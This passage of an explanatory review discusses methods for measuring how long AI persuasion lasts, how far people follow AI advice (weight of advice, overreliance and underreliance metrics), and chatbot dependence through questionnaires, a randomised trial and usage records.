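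How firmly people held a view beforehand may also affect whether a change lasts. For the first conversation in the UK study, the researchers chose stances with moderate public support. Many people probably have no settled opinion on these, so a new answer may not last. The believers in the 2024 study described a theory of their own and rated it as probably true. A firm belief like that might be harder to change but slower to return. Costello and colleagues suggest that beliefs about unfolding events are easier to change because they have not yet hardened, but the chatbot lowered those beliefs by only about 7 points, roughly half of what similar conversations achieved with established theories. These studies differ in both subject and firmness of belief, so they can't show which matters more. An experiment could separate the two by having the same people discuss a firmly held and a loosely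 held political opinion, and a firmly held and a loosely held factual belief.

The choice of estimator matters less, although in the election data it raised the figure from 26 to 34 percent. Drop-out may matter more, especially where the remaining effect is small. In the ten-month study, people whom an AI had tried to persuade returned at about the same rate as people whom a human had tried to persuade, and the AI's lead over the humans remained after reweighting and under bounds for uneven drop-out. But the AI's own effect of 1.9 points is measured against the control group, and the lower end of its interval is only 0.4 points. If people who still agreed with the AI were slightly more willing than others to answer again, that difference could account for much of the effect.

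### Persistence as evidence against demand effects

Participants who raise their ratings to please the researchers (a demand effect) have little reason to do so again months later, when they may not remember what the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore count their lasting effect as evidence against demand effects. Costello and colleagues make the same argument from their one- and two-month follow-ups, and cite earlier experiments that found little sign of demand effects in anonymous online studies.

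The argument holds only for the part of the effect that lasted. In the ten-month study, 11 of the 12.9 points disappeared, and any mixture of forgetting, counterarguments and politeness could explain the loss. If 3 of the original points had come from politeness, the real effect would have been 9.9 points, and the share retained would have been 19 percent instead of 14. A demand effect like this at the start makes real persuasion look less durable than it is.

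It also assumes that people can't connect the two surveys, but the repeated questions in the ten-month study made that fairly easy. The second Trump survey is a better test because it concerned a new event and went to a wider pool of people. A participant would have had to recall an argument from two months earlier, guess that the new survey was related, and work out what the researchers hoped to hear. That is unlikely, but the evidence comes from only 270 people.

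It is hard to attribute a 4-point effect after a month to a few polite or careless participants, but a few people who remember the study and want to be consistent could account for a noticeable part of a lasting effect of 1.9 points.

### Repeated conversations

Each of these follow-ups measured the effect that remained after one conversation on a subject, but people who use a chatbot every day may return to the same subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effect of repetition as an open question. Many of their participants had several conversations, but within each study these covered a different policy each time, so they provide little evidence about whether repeated arguments for one policy have a cumulative effect.

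Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points, and 36 percent of the accumulated change remains a month later. With one conversation a month, she would be 13.6 points above her starting view after the second conversation and 14.9 after the third, and she would level off at 15.6. With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, she would level off at about 47 points. Hardly anyone would move that far, because people would run out of room on the scale and the AI would run out of new arguments. At some point, each further conversation must therefore add less than the last.

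It is also unclear how quickly that happens. A second conversation might revive arguments the person had half forgotten, or she might have thought of good objections since the first. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of secret persuasion had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence here because the chatbot could argue only when a user raised the subject. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one, two or four conversations about the same policy, all finishing on the same day, and survey them a month later. It would also need a group that had one conversation about the policy and then several neutral ones, because people who return for four sessions may grow more comfortable with the chatbot whatever it talks about.

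## Measuring how far people follow AI advice

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an AI to change someone's mind. Outside experiments, people more often ask a chatbot their own questions and then decide what to do with its answers. Researchers call it "reliance" when someone follows an AI's advice in a particular decision. Someone can rely on a chatbot for one decision without becoming dependent on it.

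### First answer, advice, final answer

Researchers usually measure reliance with the judge-advisor procedure, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from each other. A person (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. For example, a doctor might diagnose pneumonia, learn that the AI suggests bronchitis, and then choose between them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants were asked for a first answer before they saw the advice.

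When the possible answers are fixed, two fractions describe what people did:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ decisions in which the first answer differed from the AI's

Suppose a person and an AI answer 200 yes-or-no questions. Their first answers match on 100, and the person keeps those answers. They disagree on the other 100, and the person switches to the AI's answer on 65 of them. The agreement fraction is 165 ÷ 200, or 82.5 percent, and the switch fraction is 65 ÷ 100, or 65 percent. If the researchers added 200 easy questions on which both gave the same answer from the start, the agreement fraction would rise to 91 percent, but the advice would still have changed 65 answers.

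As with belief ratings, some answers would change even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen from people's confidence in their first answer:

chance of switching without persuasion = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

The formula treats someone who is certain as never switching by chance, and someone who is guessing as switching half the time. On questions where people's average confidence was about 21 percent, it gives a chance switching rate of 40 percent, so a switch fraction of 60 percent would be 20 points above chance. If people were 95 percent confident, the same 60 percent would be almost entirely due to the advice. The formula probably overstates random switching, since a person who guessed a few minutes ago may well repeat the guess. A control group that answered twice without advice would measure random switching directly.

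### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and then answers 55, they have moved 15 of the 20 points between their estimate and the advice, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula resembles the "room covered" index for belief change, but it divides by the distance to the advice instead of the distance to the end of the scale.

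If a person's first estimate and the advice are both 40, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. The person may have become more confident, but her final estimate can't show whether she would have followed different advice. Researchers should therefore leave such cases out, rather than count them as 0 or 1, and report how many there were.

If a person first answers 40 and the AI advises 60, a final answer of 65 gives a weight of 1.25, and a final answer of 35 gives −0.25. Researchers often set weights above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0, or drop these cases. This keeps a few extreme weights from dominating the average, but it can also hide real reasoning, since a person who moves past the advice may have taken the AI's 60 as a sign that the true value was higher than either of them had thought. It is better to report how common these cases are and to show the average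 with and without the adjustment. Some versions of the formula use absolute distances, which score a move away from the advice, from 40 to 35, the same as a move toward it, from 40 to 45.

The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who goes from 59 to 62 after receiving the advice 60 gets a weight of 3. Researchers can limit this problem by setting a minimum distance between the first estimate and the advice beforehand, or by reporting the median. Like an average treatment effect, an average weight of 0.5 can hide a split between people who adopted the advice completely and people who ignored it.

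Readers who compare studies should check the formula each one gives. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33.

### When following advice is a mistake

A weight of 0.75 or a switch fraction of 65 percent doesn't show whether someone used the advice well. Following an adviser who knows more than you do is usually sensible, and ignoring one can lead to mistakes. To judge that, researchers also need to know whether the advice was right.

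Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. As Raees and Papangelis describe it, they proposed a pair of measures that apply only to decisions in which the first answer and the advice differ:

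relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases in which the AI was right and the person was wrong

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 60, and the person switches to its answer on 45 of those. The AI is wrong on the other 40, and the person switches on 20.

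| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | (45 + 20) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Overreliance | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| Underreliance | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 45 ÷ 60 | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| Final accuracy | (45 + 20) ÷ 100 | 65% |

The switch fraction and the accuracy are equal only by coincidence, because she wrongly switched in 20 cases and rightly kept her own answer in another 20.

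Her overreliance rate was 50 percent, meaning she accepted half of the AI's mistakes, but she was still right more often than if she had always followed the AI (60 times) or never followed it (40 times). She did better because she switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right (75 percent) than when it was wrong (50 percent). If she had switched in 65 cases chosen at random, she would have been right about 53 times. Ignoring all advice gives an overreliance rate of zero but the lowest accuracy of these four approaches, so overreliance should be reported together with underreliance.

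Studies also calculate overreliance differently. In this example, relative self-reliance is 100 percent minus overreliance and relative AI reliance is 100 percent minus underreliance, so the two pairs of measures contain the same information. But the review's appendix divides the 20 wrong switches by all 100 disagreements, which gives an overreliance rate of 20 percent. An older approach also counts cases in which the person and the AI gave the same wrong answer from the start. If that happened in 10 of the other 100 questions, the rate would be 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 20, 50 or 60 percent overreliance. A third scheme, which two of the reviewed studies use, calls it "beneficial over-reliance" when someone abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one.

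When a question has more than two possible answers, someone who switches to a wrong AI answer may have been wrong already. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had medical doctors choose among four diagnoses. They counted any switch to an incorrect AI diagnosis as overreliance, even if the doctor's first diagnosis was also wrong.

### What the best use of the advice would achieve

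A person could avoid all overreliance and underreliance only by knowing exactly when the AI was wrong, and someone who knew that would hardly need its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fairer comparison, with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the person, knows how reliable that information is, and always takes the option with the best expected result.

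Suppose the AI in the example reports high confidence in 50 of the 100 disagreements and is right in 40 of them. It reports low confidence in the other 50 and is right in 20. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when its confidence is high, which gives 40 correct answers, and otherwise keeps the first answer, which gives 30 more. The benchmark is therefore 70 correct answers. Without the confidence reports, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, which gives 60 correct answers. The person's score of 65 is halfway between the two.

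The framework also separates following advice too often from following the wrong advice. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI 50 times, but the person followed it 65 times. Someone who had to follow it 65 times would do best by following all 50 high-confidence answers and 15 of the others, which would give about 67 correct answers. Three of the five points the person lost therefore come from following too often, and the other two from choosing the wrong cases. Encouraging the person to rely on themselves more would help with the first problem, while teaching them to pay attention to the AI's confidence would help with the second.

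Even the ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's 10 high-confidence mistakes and rejects its 20 correct low-confidence answers, which gives an overreliance rate of 25 percent and an underreliance rate of 33 percent. An experiment that treats every accepted error as poor judgment therefore holds people to a standard that nobody with their information could meet.

The benchmark depends on what the researchers include. A doctor who can see the patient may know things the researchers didn't record, so she could beat a benchmark calculated from the AI's confidence alone. The harm from each kind of mistake matters too. When the AI is right 80 percent of the time, following it is better only if a wrong switch does less than four times as much harm as a missed correction, and in medicine the harm can easily exceed that.

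### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured whether people's reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported final accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement fractions, eight switch fractions, and one weight of advice.

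According to the review's coding, four studies reported overreliance but not underreliance or relative AI reliance. In those studies, it is hard to tell whether a change that reduced overreliance helped people spot mistakes or only made them more suspicious of all advice. The review lists several designs that improved reliance, including some that make people think before they accept an answer. It also lists designs that made reliance worse or had no clear effect. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the studies used different measures.

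The counts make accuracy, agreement and switching look less common as measures than they are, because the reviewers excluded studies that used only those measures. The included studies also contain few tasks with numerical answers, where weight of advice is most useful. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results may not apply to professionals who use a real system in their own work.

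### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how reliable an AI's advice is, which they must be able to do to use it well. Participants answered 30 two-option questions and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant. Its position matched the participant's first answer in two of the four. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

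The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, people had been unsure about the fifth question. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so every switch was overreliance.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | AI always right before | AI right half of the time | AI always wrong before |
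|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only when the researchers told them the correct answers. In the last row, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded more people (48 versus 38 percent), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

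Not all of these switches show poor judgment. When the AI had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer to a question people were unsure about, 96 percent followed it. This was reasonable given what they knew, although a study that counted only errors would record it as extreme overreliance. The 61 percent in the first row are harder to defend. They had learned four times in a row that the AI was wrong, and on a two-option question, a reliably wrong adviser shows which answer to avoid. They lost little by following it, because the researchers had made the AI right on the fifth question for about half of the participants, but the participants couldn't have known that.

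Some of the AI's influence may come from how it explains its answers. In the third experiment, 42 percent of people who had a conversation switched answers, compared with 17 percent of those who received only a one-line hint that named an answer. Conversation can also expose mistakes. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that AIs persuaded people more often when arguing for the truth, by about 17 percentage points when people had been 90 percent confident in their first answers but only about one point when they had been 50 percent confident. People are therefore least able to notice a wrong answer on subjects they know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to ask about.

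The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, and all participants learned the correct answers. In the first conversation, before they had seen how accurate their adviser was, people switched to the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and to the human's 50 percent of the time. By the fifth conversation, they switched 90 percent of the time if the AI had always been right and 55 percent of the time if it had been right half the time. The researchers conclude that people start out trusting AI and lose that trust only when they see it fail.

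In an earlier, more encouraging experiment from 2000, discussed by Jones and colleagues, people estimated the years of historical events and learned which advisers were good without seeing the correct answers. An estimate that is centuries off reveals an adviser's ignorance, but a wrong answer to a two-option question reveals much less, and an AI can make it sound plausible.

These results come mostly from American undergraduates who had no financial reason to be accurate, and each person had only five short conversations in one session. People with more at stake might check more carefully. The AI also gave up its position in 8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to defend a false answer, so the switching rates may be lower than with an assistant that never conceded.

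### Why trust is a poor stand-in

Asking people whether they trust an AI is easier than observing what they do with its advice, but trust and reliance don't always match. Trust is an attitude, usually defined as the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour. In the first experiment, people followed the consistently wrong assistant's advice 61 percent of the time. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

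The gap also appeared among people who never learned the correct answers. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right assistant as making mistakes less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

People's trust ratings do give some indication of whether they will follow AI advice. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 decisions, once they had seen the correct answer. The ratings were strongly correlated with whether people accepted the AI's next suggestion. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise. The researchers then had the AI show supporting explanations to people with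 low trust and reasons for doubt to people with high trust. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent, which also suggests that the ratings were informative.

Each group included only 20 doctors, and with an AI that was right in 71 percent of cases, a group had fewer than 200 mistakes to accept or reject. The researchers did not randomly assign levels of trust, so some of the difference between high and low trust may reflect other differences between the doctors.

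Trust ratings can therefore show whether someone is becoming more or less inclined to follow an AI, especially if researchers ask the same person repeatedly. They can't show how often that person follows it, because people also accept advice to save time or effort, and may reject advice from a system they generally trust. They also can't show whether the person's reliance is appropriate. A trust rating of 8 out of 10 might be sensible for an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and dangerous for one that is right half of the time. Behaviour is also a poor guide to trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several methods of estimating trust from how people interacted with an AI, and none could reliably detect when trust was very high or very low.

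### When the advice comes first

Most people who ask a chatbot a question haven't written down their own answer first, so researchers can't tell whether they changed their minds. Researchers therefore can't calculate the switch fraction, weight of advice, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. They can still calculate the agreement fraction, final accuracy and how often people's final answers repeat the AI's mistakes. But these figures don't separate people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone.

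Asking people for a first answer would restore the missing measures, but it could also change how they behave. People who have committed to an answer have thought about the question and have a reason to defend their view, so the judge-advisor procedure may underestimate how readily people accept a chatbot's answer in ordinary use.

Reliance is also hard to measure in conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that these conversations often contain no single piece of advice to accept or reject. A user may ask follow-up questions, adopt one paragraph of a reply and reject another, or accept the chatbot's framing of the problem while disagreeing with its conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text ends up in a user's final draft, and whether she checks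 its sources. Copying alone is an ambiguous measure, since a user may copy a paragraph after checking every claim in it, or put a false claim in her own words without checking it.

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied university students who used ChatGPT during quizzes in autumn 2023. Many of the students had no first answer to compare with their final one because they were still learning the material. For each of 315 conversations, the researchers instead recorded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether its reply addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was correct. Since a wrong reply could not count as relevant, there were 12 possible combinations. In one of them, the student follows good advice but still answers wrongly, which the usual measures would miss or mislabel as rejecting the advice.

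The researchers found that students relied little on ChatGPT overall. But their coding doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed, because a student who already knew the answer and asked only for confirmation would receive the same code as one who learned it from the conversation.

Random assignment can solve much of this problem. Researchers could insert the same mistake into the AI's replies for one group and have another group answer without AI. Suppose 40 percent of the AI group make the mistake in their final answers, and 15 percent of the control group make it on their own. The 25-point difference is the share of people whom the AI misled, provided it didn't also talk anyone out of the mistake. Researchers wouldn't need to collect people's first answers, and the method would work with long conversations as well as single replies. They would also need to give some people correct replies,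 to find out how much good advice users accept.

The method still needs questions with a correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a partner may never find out which choice was right. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking at whether people reached their goals and how they felt later, sometimes after days or weeks. They would call it overreliance if someone relied on the AI and didn't get the result they wanted. But a person can fail through bad luck after following good advice, or succeed despite bad advice. If researchers randomly assign some people to receive the advice, outcomes can show whether it helped on average, but not whether any one person was wrong to follow it.

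## Measuring dependence with questionnaires and usage records

Dependence is a lasting state in which someone feels a need for a system or does worse without it, whereas reliance concerns a particular decision. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* acknowledges that researchers have no standard definition of dependence on generative AI. Many borrow one from research on internet or phone addiction.

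Dependence is also different from heavy use, habit and attachment. Heavy use is a matter of amount, such as hours or messages. A habit is opening the chatbot automatically, perhaps at the sight of a blank document, whether or not anything would go wrong without it. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular system. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users described their reaction as grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. A student who can't start an essay without a chatbot, but would happily swap one chatbot for another, is dependent but not attached.

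### Three hard cases

Whether a person depends on AI is a separate question from whether the dependence harms them. A blind woman who needs an AI app to read her letters aloud is dependent on it, but there is nothing wrong with that. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) made the same point to their participants by mentioning people who depend on glasses to see.

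A programmer who uses AI all day but believes he could stop would work more slowly without it. That alone doesn't make him dependent, because losing any useful tool slows people down. The fairer comparison is with how well he would work if he had never started using AI. By that standard he is a heavy user but not dependent, provided he is right that he could stop. One programmer in Milton and colleagues' study was spending more time reviewing code than writing it and had noticed their coding skills starting to fade. Only a test without the AI could show whether the same has happened to the first programmer.

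A lonely man talks with a chatbot for ten minutes most evenings and becomes very distressed when the service is down. He uses it far less than the programmer, but he is dependent on it.

### What the questionnaires contain

Most researchers measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a list of statements, called items, and then adding up or averaging the answers. These are some of the main scales:

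| Scale | Items | Themes | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 | Discomfort without chatbots, compulsive use, trouble managing without them | Smartphone and social media addiction |
| LLM-D12 | 12 | Six items on tasks and decisions, six on companionship | Written for language models |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation, negative consequences, discomfort when access is limited | Behavioural addiction |
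| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, mood change, negative impacts | Problematic internet use, and interviews |
| Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory | 20 | Feeling that the bond is real, separation anxiety, emotional investment, romance | Interviews with 52 emotionally engaged users |

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version*, a paper on the LLM-D12, that scales based on addiction research are suited to detecting harmful overuse but usually place every kind of reliance on one continuum. Someone who uses AI heavily to save time can then get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness.

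The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale shows how this can happen. People rate its eight items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Suppose the lonely man gives a 7 to feeling anxious without chatbots and to finding life without them uncomfortable, and a 1 to everything else. His total is 20. The programmer gives a 7 to using chatbots even for easy tasks, keeping them open in the background and spending more and more time on them, and a 1 to the rest. His total is 26, although he isn't dependent. Rising use is a classic sign of addiction, but people also use a new tool more as they discover what it can do.

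The LLM-D12 would distinguish the two men better because it scores instrumental and relationship dependence separately. The instrumental items include "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and the relationship items include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Some items still measure preference more than need. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026), "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making" is meant to capture use of the model as the primary source of help. The programmer could agree with that item and still manage well without the model.

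Other scales mix dependence with reliance. *GAI Dependence Scale*, by Zhang, Leng and Xu, includes discomfort when people can't use generative AI, but also "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes", which describes how someone handles particular answers. By contrast, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a five-item scale on 5,855 people that is meant to measure emotional dependence separately from task use and time spent.

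The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory measures attachment more than dependence. Only its separation anxiety items, about distress at losing the AI, come close to the felt need in the definition.

### What reliability and factor analysis establish

Researchers who publish a scale usually report its internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

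α = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If answers to different items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. If answers to all the items rose and fell together perfectly, alpha would be 1.

Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, gave a Spanish version of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale to 200 students in Paraguay. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, but its own standard deviations give 0.88. The eight item variances add up to about 25.6, and the variance of the total is about 112. Both alphas count as good. Tran and colleagues found alphas of 0.86 for the instrumental half of the LLM-D12 and 0.85 for the relationship half.

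A high alpha means that the items measure something in common on the day people answer them. It doesn't show that a person would get a similar score a month later, which matters because dependence is a lasting state. Barrios and colleagues surveyed their students only once, so they couldn't test this.

Factor analysis tests how many underlying traits could explain the pattern of answers. In the Paraguayan data, one trait fit the answers fairly well. An item's loading is its correlation with the trait, and the square of the loading is the share of the variation in the item's answers that the trait explains. "Life without chatbots would be uncomfortable" had a loading of 0.87, so the trait explains 76 percent of the variation in its answers. Keeping chatbots open in the background had a loading of 0.54, so the trait explains only 29 percent, perhaps because keeping them open is often a habit.

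Other questionnaires appear to measure several traits. Tran and colleagues confirmed that the two halves of the LLM-D12 measure related but distinct things. They admitted only people who used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so the study can't show how common dependence is among Spanish speakers. Chen, Xue and colleagues found four factors in the bonding inventory using half of a sample of emotionally engaged Chinese users, and confirmed them with the other half. A model with a single factor fitted much worse.

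Neither method can show which trait a questionnaire measures, because enthusiasm for AI, a tendency to agree with statements, and real dependence could each produce a single factor. Questionnaire designers often guard against the tendency to agree by reversing some items, so that agreeing lowers the score. Chen, Xue and colleagues removed all their reversed items because the answers to them formed a separate factor, so the final inventory lacks this check.

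### Whether a high score predicts harm

The evidence that dependence causes harm is weak. In Barrios and colleagues' study, students who screened positive for anxiety scored 23.8 on a dependence scale that runs from 8 to 56, compared with 20.7 for the others. The relationship was no longer detectable once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study. Dependence scores were also very weakly correlated with the severity of anxiety (0.07) and depression (0.10), although the intervals around both reach about 0.2. A single survey couldn't show whether dependence makes students anxious or anxious students turn to chatbots, even if the correlation were strong.

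Some scales include harm in the dependence score. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Conversational AI Dependence Scale, designed for Chinese college students, which has "negative impacts" as one of its four parts. If a study using this scale found that high scorers were doing badly, the result would partly reflect the harm already counted in the score. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* avoids one problem by measuring dependence in its first survey, before the later outcome. But its eight items, adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, cover reduced efficiency as well as loss of control and withdrawal, so the score may still overlap with the outcome the study set out to explain, which was engagement at work.

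The same overlap can make a bond with an AI look beneficial. People who scored higher on the bonding inventory also reported more flourishing (a correlation of 0.53), but the researchers had reworded the flourishing questions to be about the AI, as in "Interacting with this AI makes me feel that my life has meaning and purpose". Someone who is fond of a chatbot will tend to agree with both sets of statements.

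*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* uses the same eight-item scale as Barrios and colleagues but treats the score as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so no total score marks where dependence begins.

### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues compared people's questionnaire answers with whether they considered themselves dependent. In the summer of 2025, they asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly to describe AI dependence in their own words and to complete items from several existing scales. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent. Yet their overall scores on every dependence scale fell on the "disagree" side, as did everyone else's. Their typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 among the others. Both groups typically gave the lowest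 possible answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots".

The researchers conclude that the scales don't match young adults' experience, but the data support a narrower claim. People who called themselves dependent tended to score higher. On the dependence items that best separated them from those who didn't, the correlations with self-described dependence ranged from 0.39 to 0.50. The scales therefore rank people in roughly the expected order. The mismatch comes from treating the middle of the scale as the point where dependence starts, which nobody has established.

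In their written accounts, participants described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, using it to save time, and relying on it for schoolwork, decisions and handling their emotions. Many felt their abilities were fading and had begun to doubt themselves. Addiction-based items about lost sleep or hiding one's use miss most of this. The decision items in the LLM-D12 come closer, but Milton and colleagues used neither that scale nor the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale. They also removed overlapping items from the scales they did use, so their scores aren't exactly those of the original scales.

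People's own judgments of whether they are dependent aren't a perfect standard either. Calling oneself dependent correlated at 0.53 with how often a person used chatbots and at 0.50 with interest in using them in daily life. Some of the 74 people who called themselves dependent may have meant only that they used AI a lot and liked it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Surveys like these can't show whether using a chatbot makes people dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode and topic. The mode was text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and the topic was personal, non-personal or the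 person's own choice.

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which they defined as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Emotional dependence was rated from 1 to 5 and averaged only 1.45 after the first week. People who described themselves as dependent in Milton and colleagues' study scored low on the scale behind this measure, so it may miss milder forms of dependence.

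People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Someone who was growing attached to the chatbot would talk longer, and a bad month could make a person both lonelier and more likely to use it. The statistical model adjusts for people's earlier scores, but it can't adjust for what happened to them during the four weeks. To measure the effect of usage time, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts, such as five or twenty minutes a day.

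Adjusting for time may also have biased the comparison between voice and text. After this adjustment, the researchers found lower emotional dependence with both voices than with text, by 0.07 and 0.11, apparently in points on the five-point scale. But the voices themselves led people to spend more time, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 with text. Six minutes a day is ordinary for a voice user but suggests unusual keenness in a text user. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore sets keener text users against less keen voice users, which could make voice look safer even if it had no effect. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would avoid this.

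The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. Without such a group, the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show how much dependence four weeks of use creates. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of conversations, so the data also leave out any change during that week.

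### What usage records can and can't show

Companies that run chatbots record when people log on, how long they stay and what they write. These records don't depend on users' memory or honesty, and they cover far more people than surveys do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no person read. Each classifier was a language model that answered a set question about a conversation, such as whether the user seemed to depend on ChatGPT for emotional support.

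The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Classifiers generally found more emotional content in the power users' conversations, but the differences were small in a survey of 4,076 people from the two groups. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend.

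One day of heavy use was enough to make someone a power user for the rest of the study, so the group probably included people who weren't consistently heavy users. The survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones, and people chose whether to answer. The study shows that emotional use is concentrated among a small share of users, but it can't show how many of them are dependent.

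Total time is a particularly weak indicator of dependence, because a programmer may spend far more minutes with AI than a lonely man who depends on it more. In a study by Chen, Xue and colleagues, self-reported daily use had a correlation of 0.27 with the strength of people's bond with AI, so it accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. The share of conversations that were emotional had a stronger correlation, 0.44.

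Frequency of use may be a better indicator of dependence than session length. In Milton and colleagues' study, people who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length barely differed between the two groups. Some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours, and the researchers suggest that lawmakers might also consider how often people use a chatbot. However, only five of the people who called themselves dependent used chatbots for companionship, so the finding may not apply to the products those laws cover.

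A return after a break is hard to interpret. The programmer may stop every Friday evening and come back every Monday morning, which probably reflects his working week. Breaks that users don't choose, such as outages, are more revealing. Twenty login attempts in an hour suggest a stronger need than a return the next day. But in the company's records, a person who switches to a rival chatbot during the outage looks the same as one who uses no chatbot at all. Records also don't show how people felt while the service was down, so researchers would need to survey the same users during the outage and link their answers to their logs.

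## Testing what people can do when the AI is taken away

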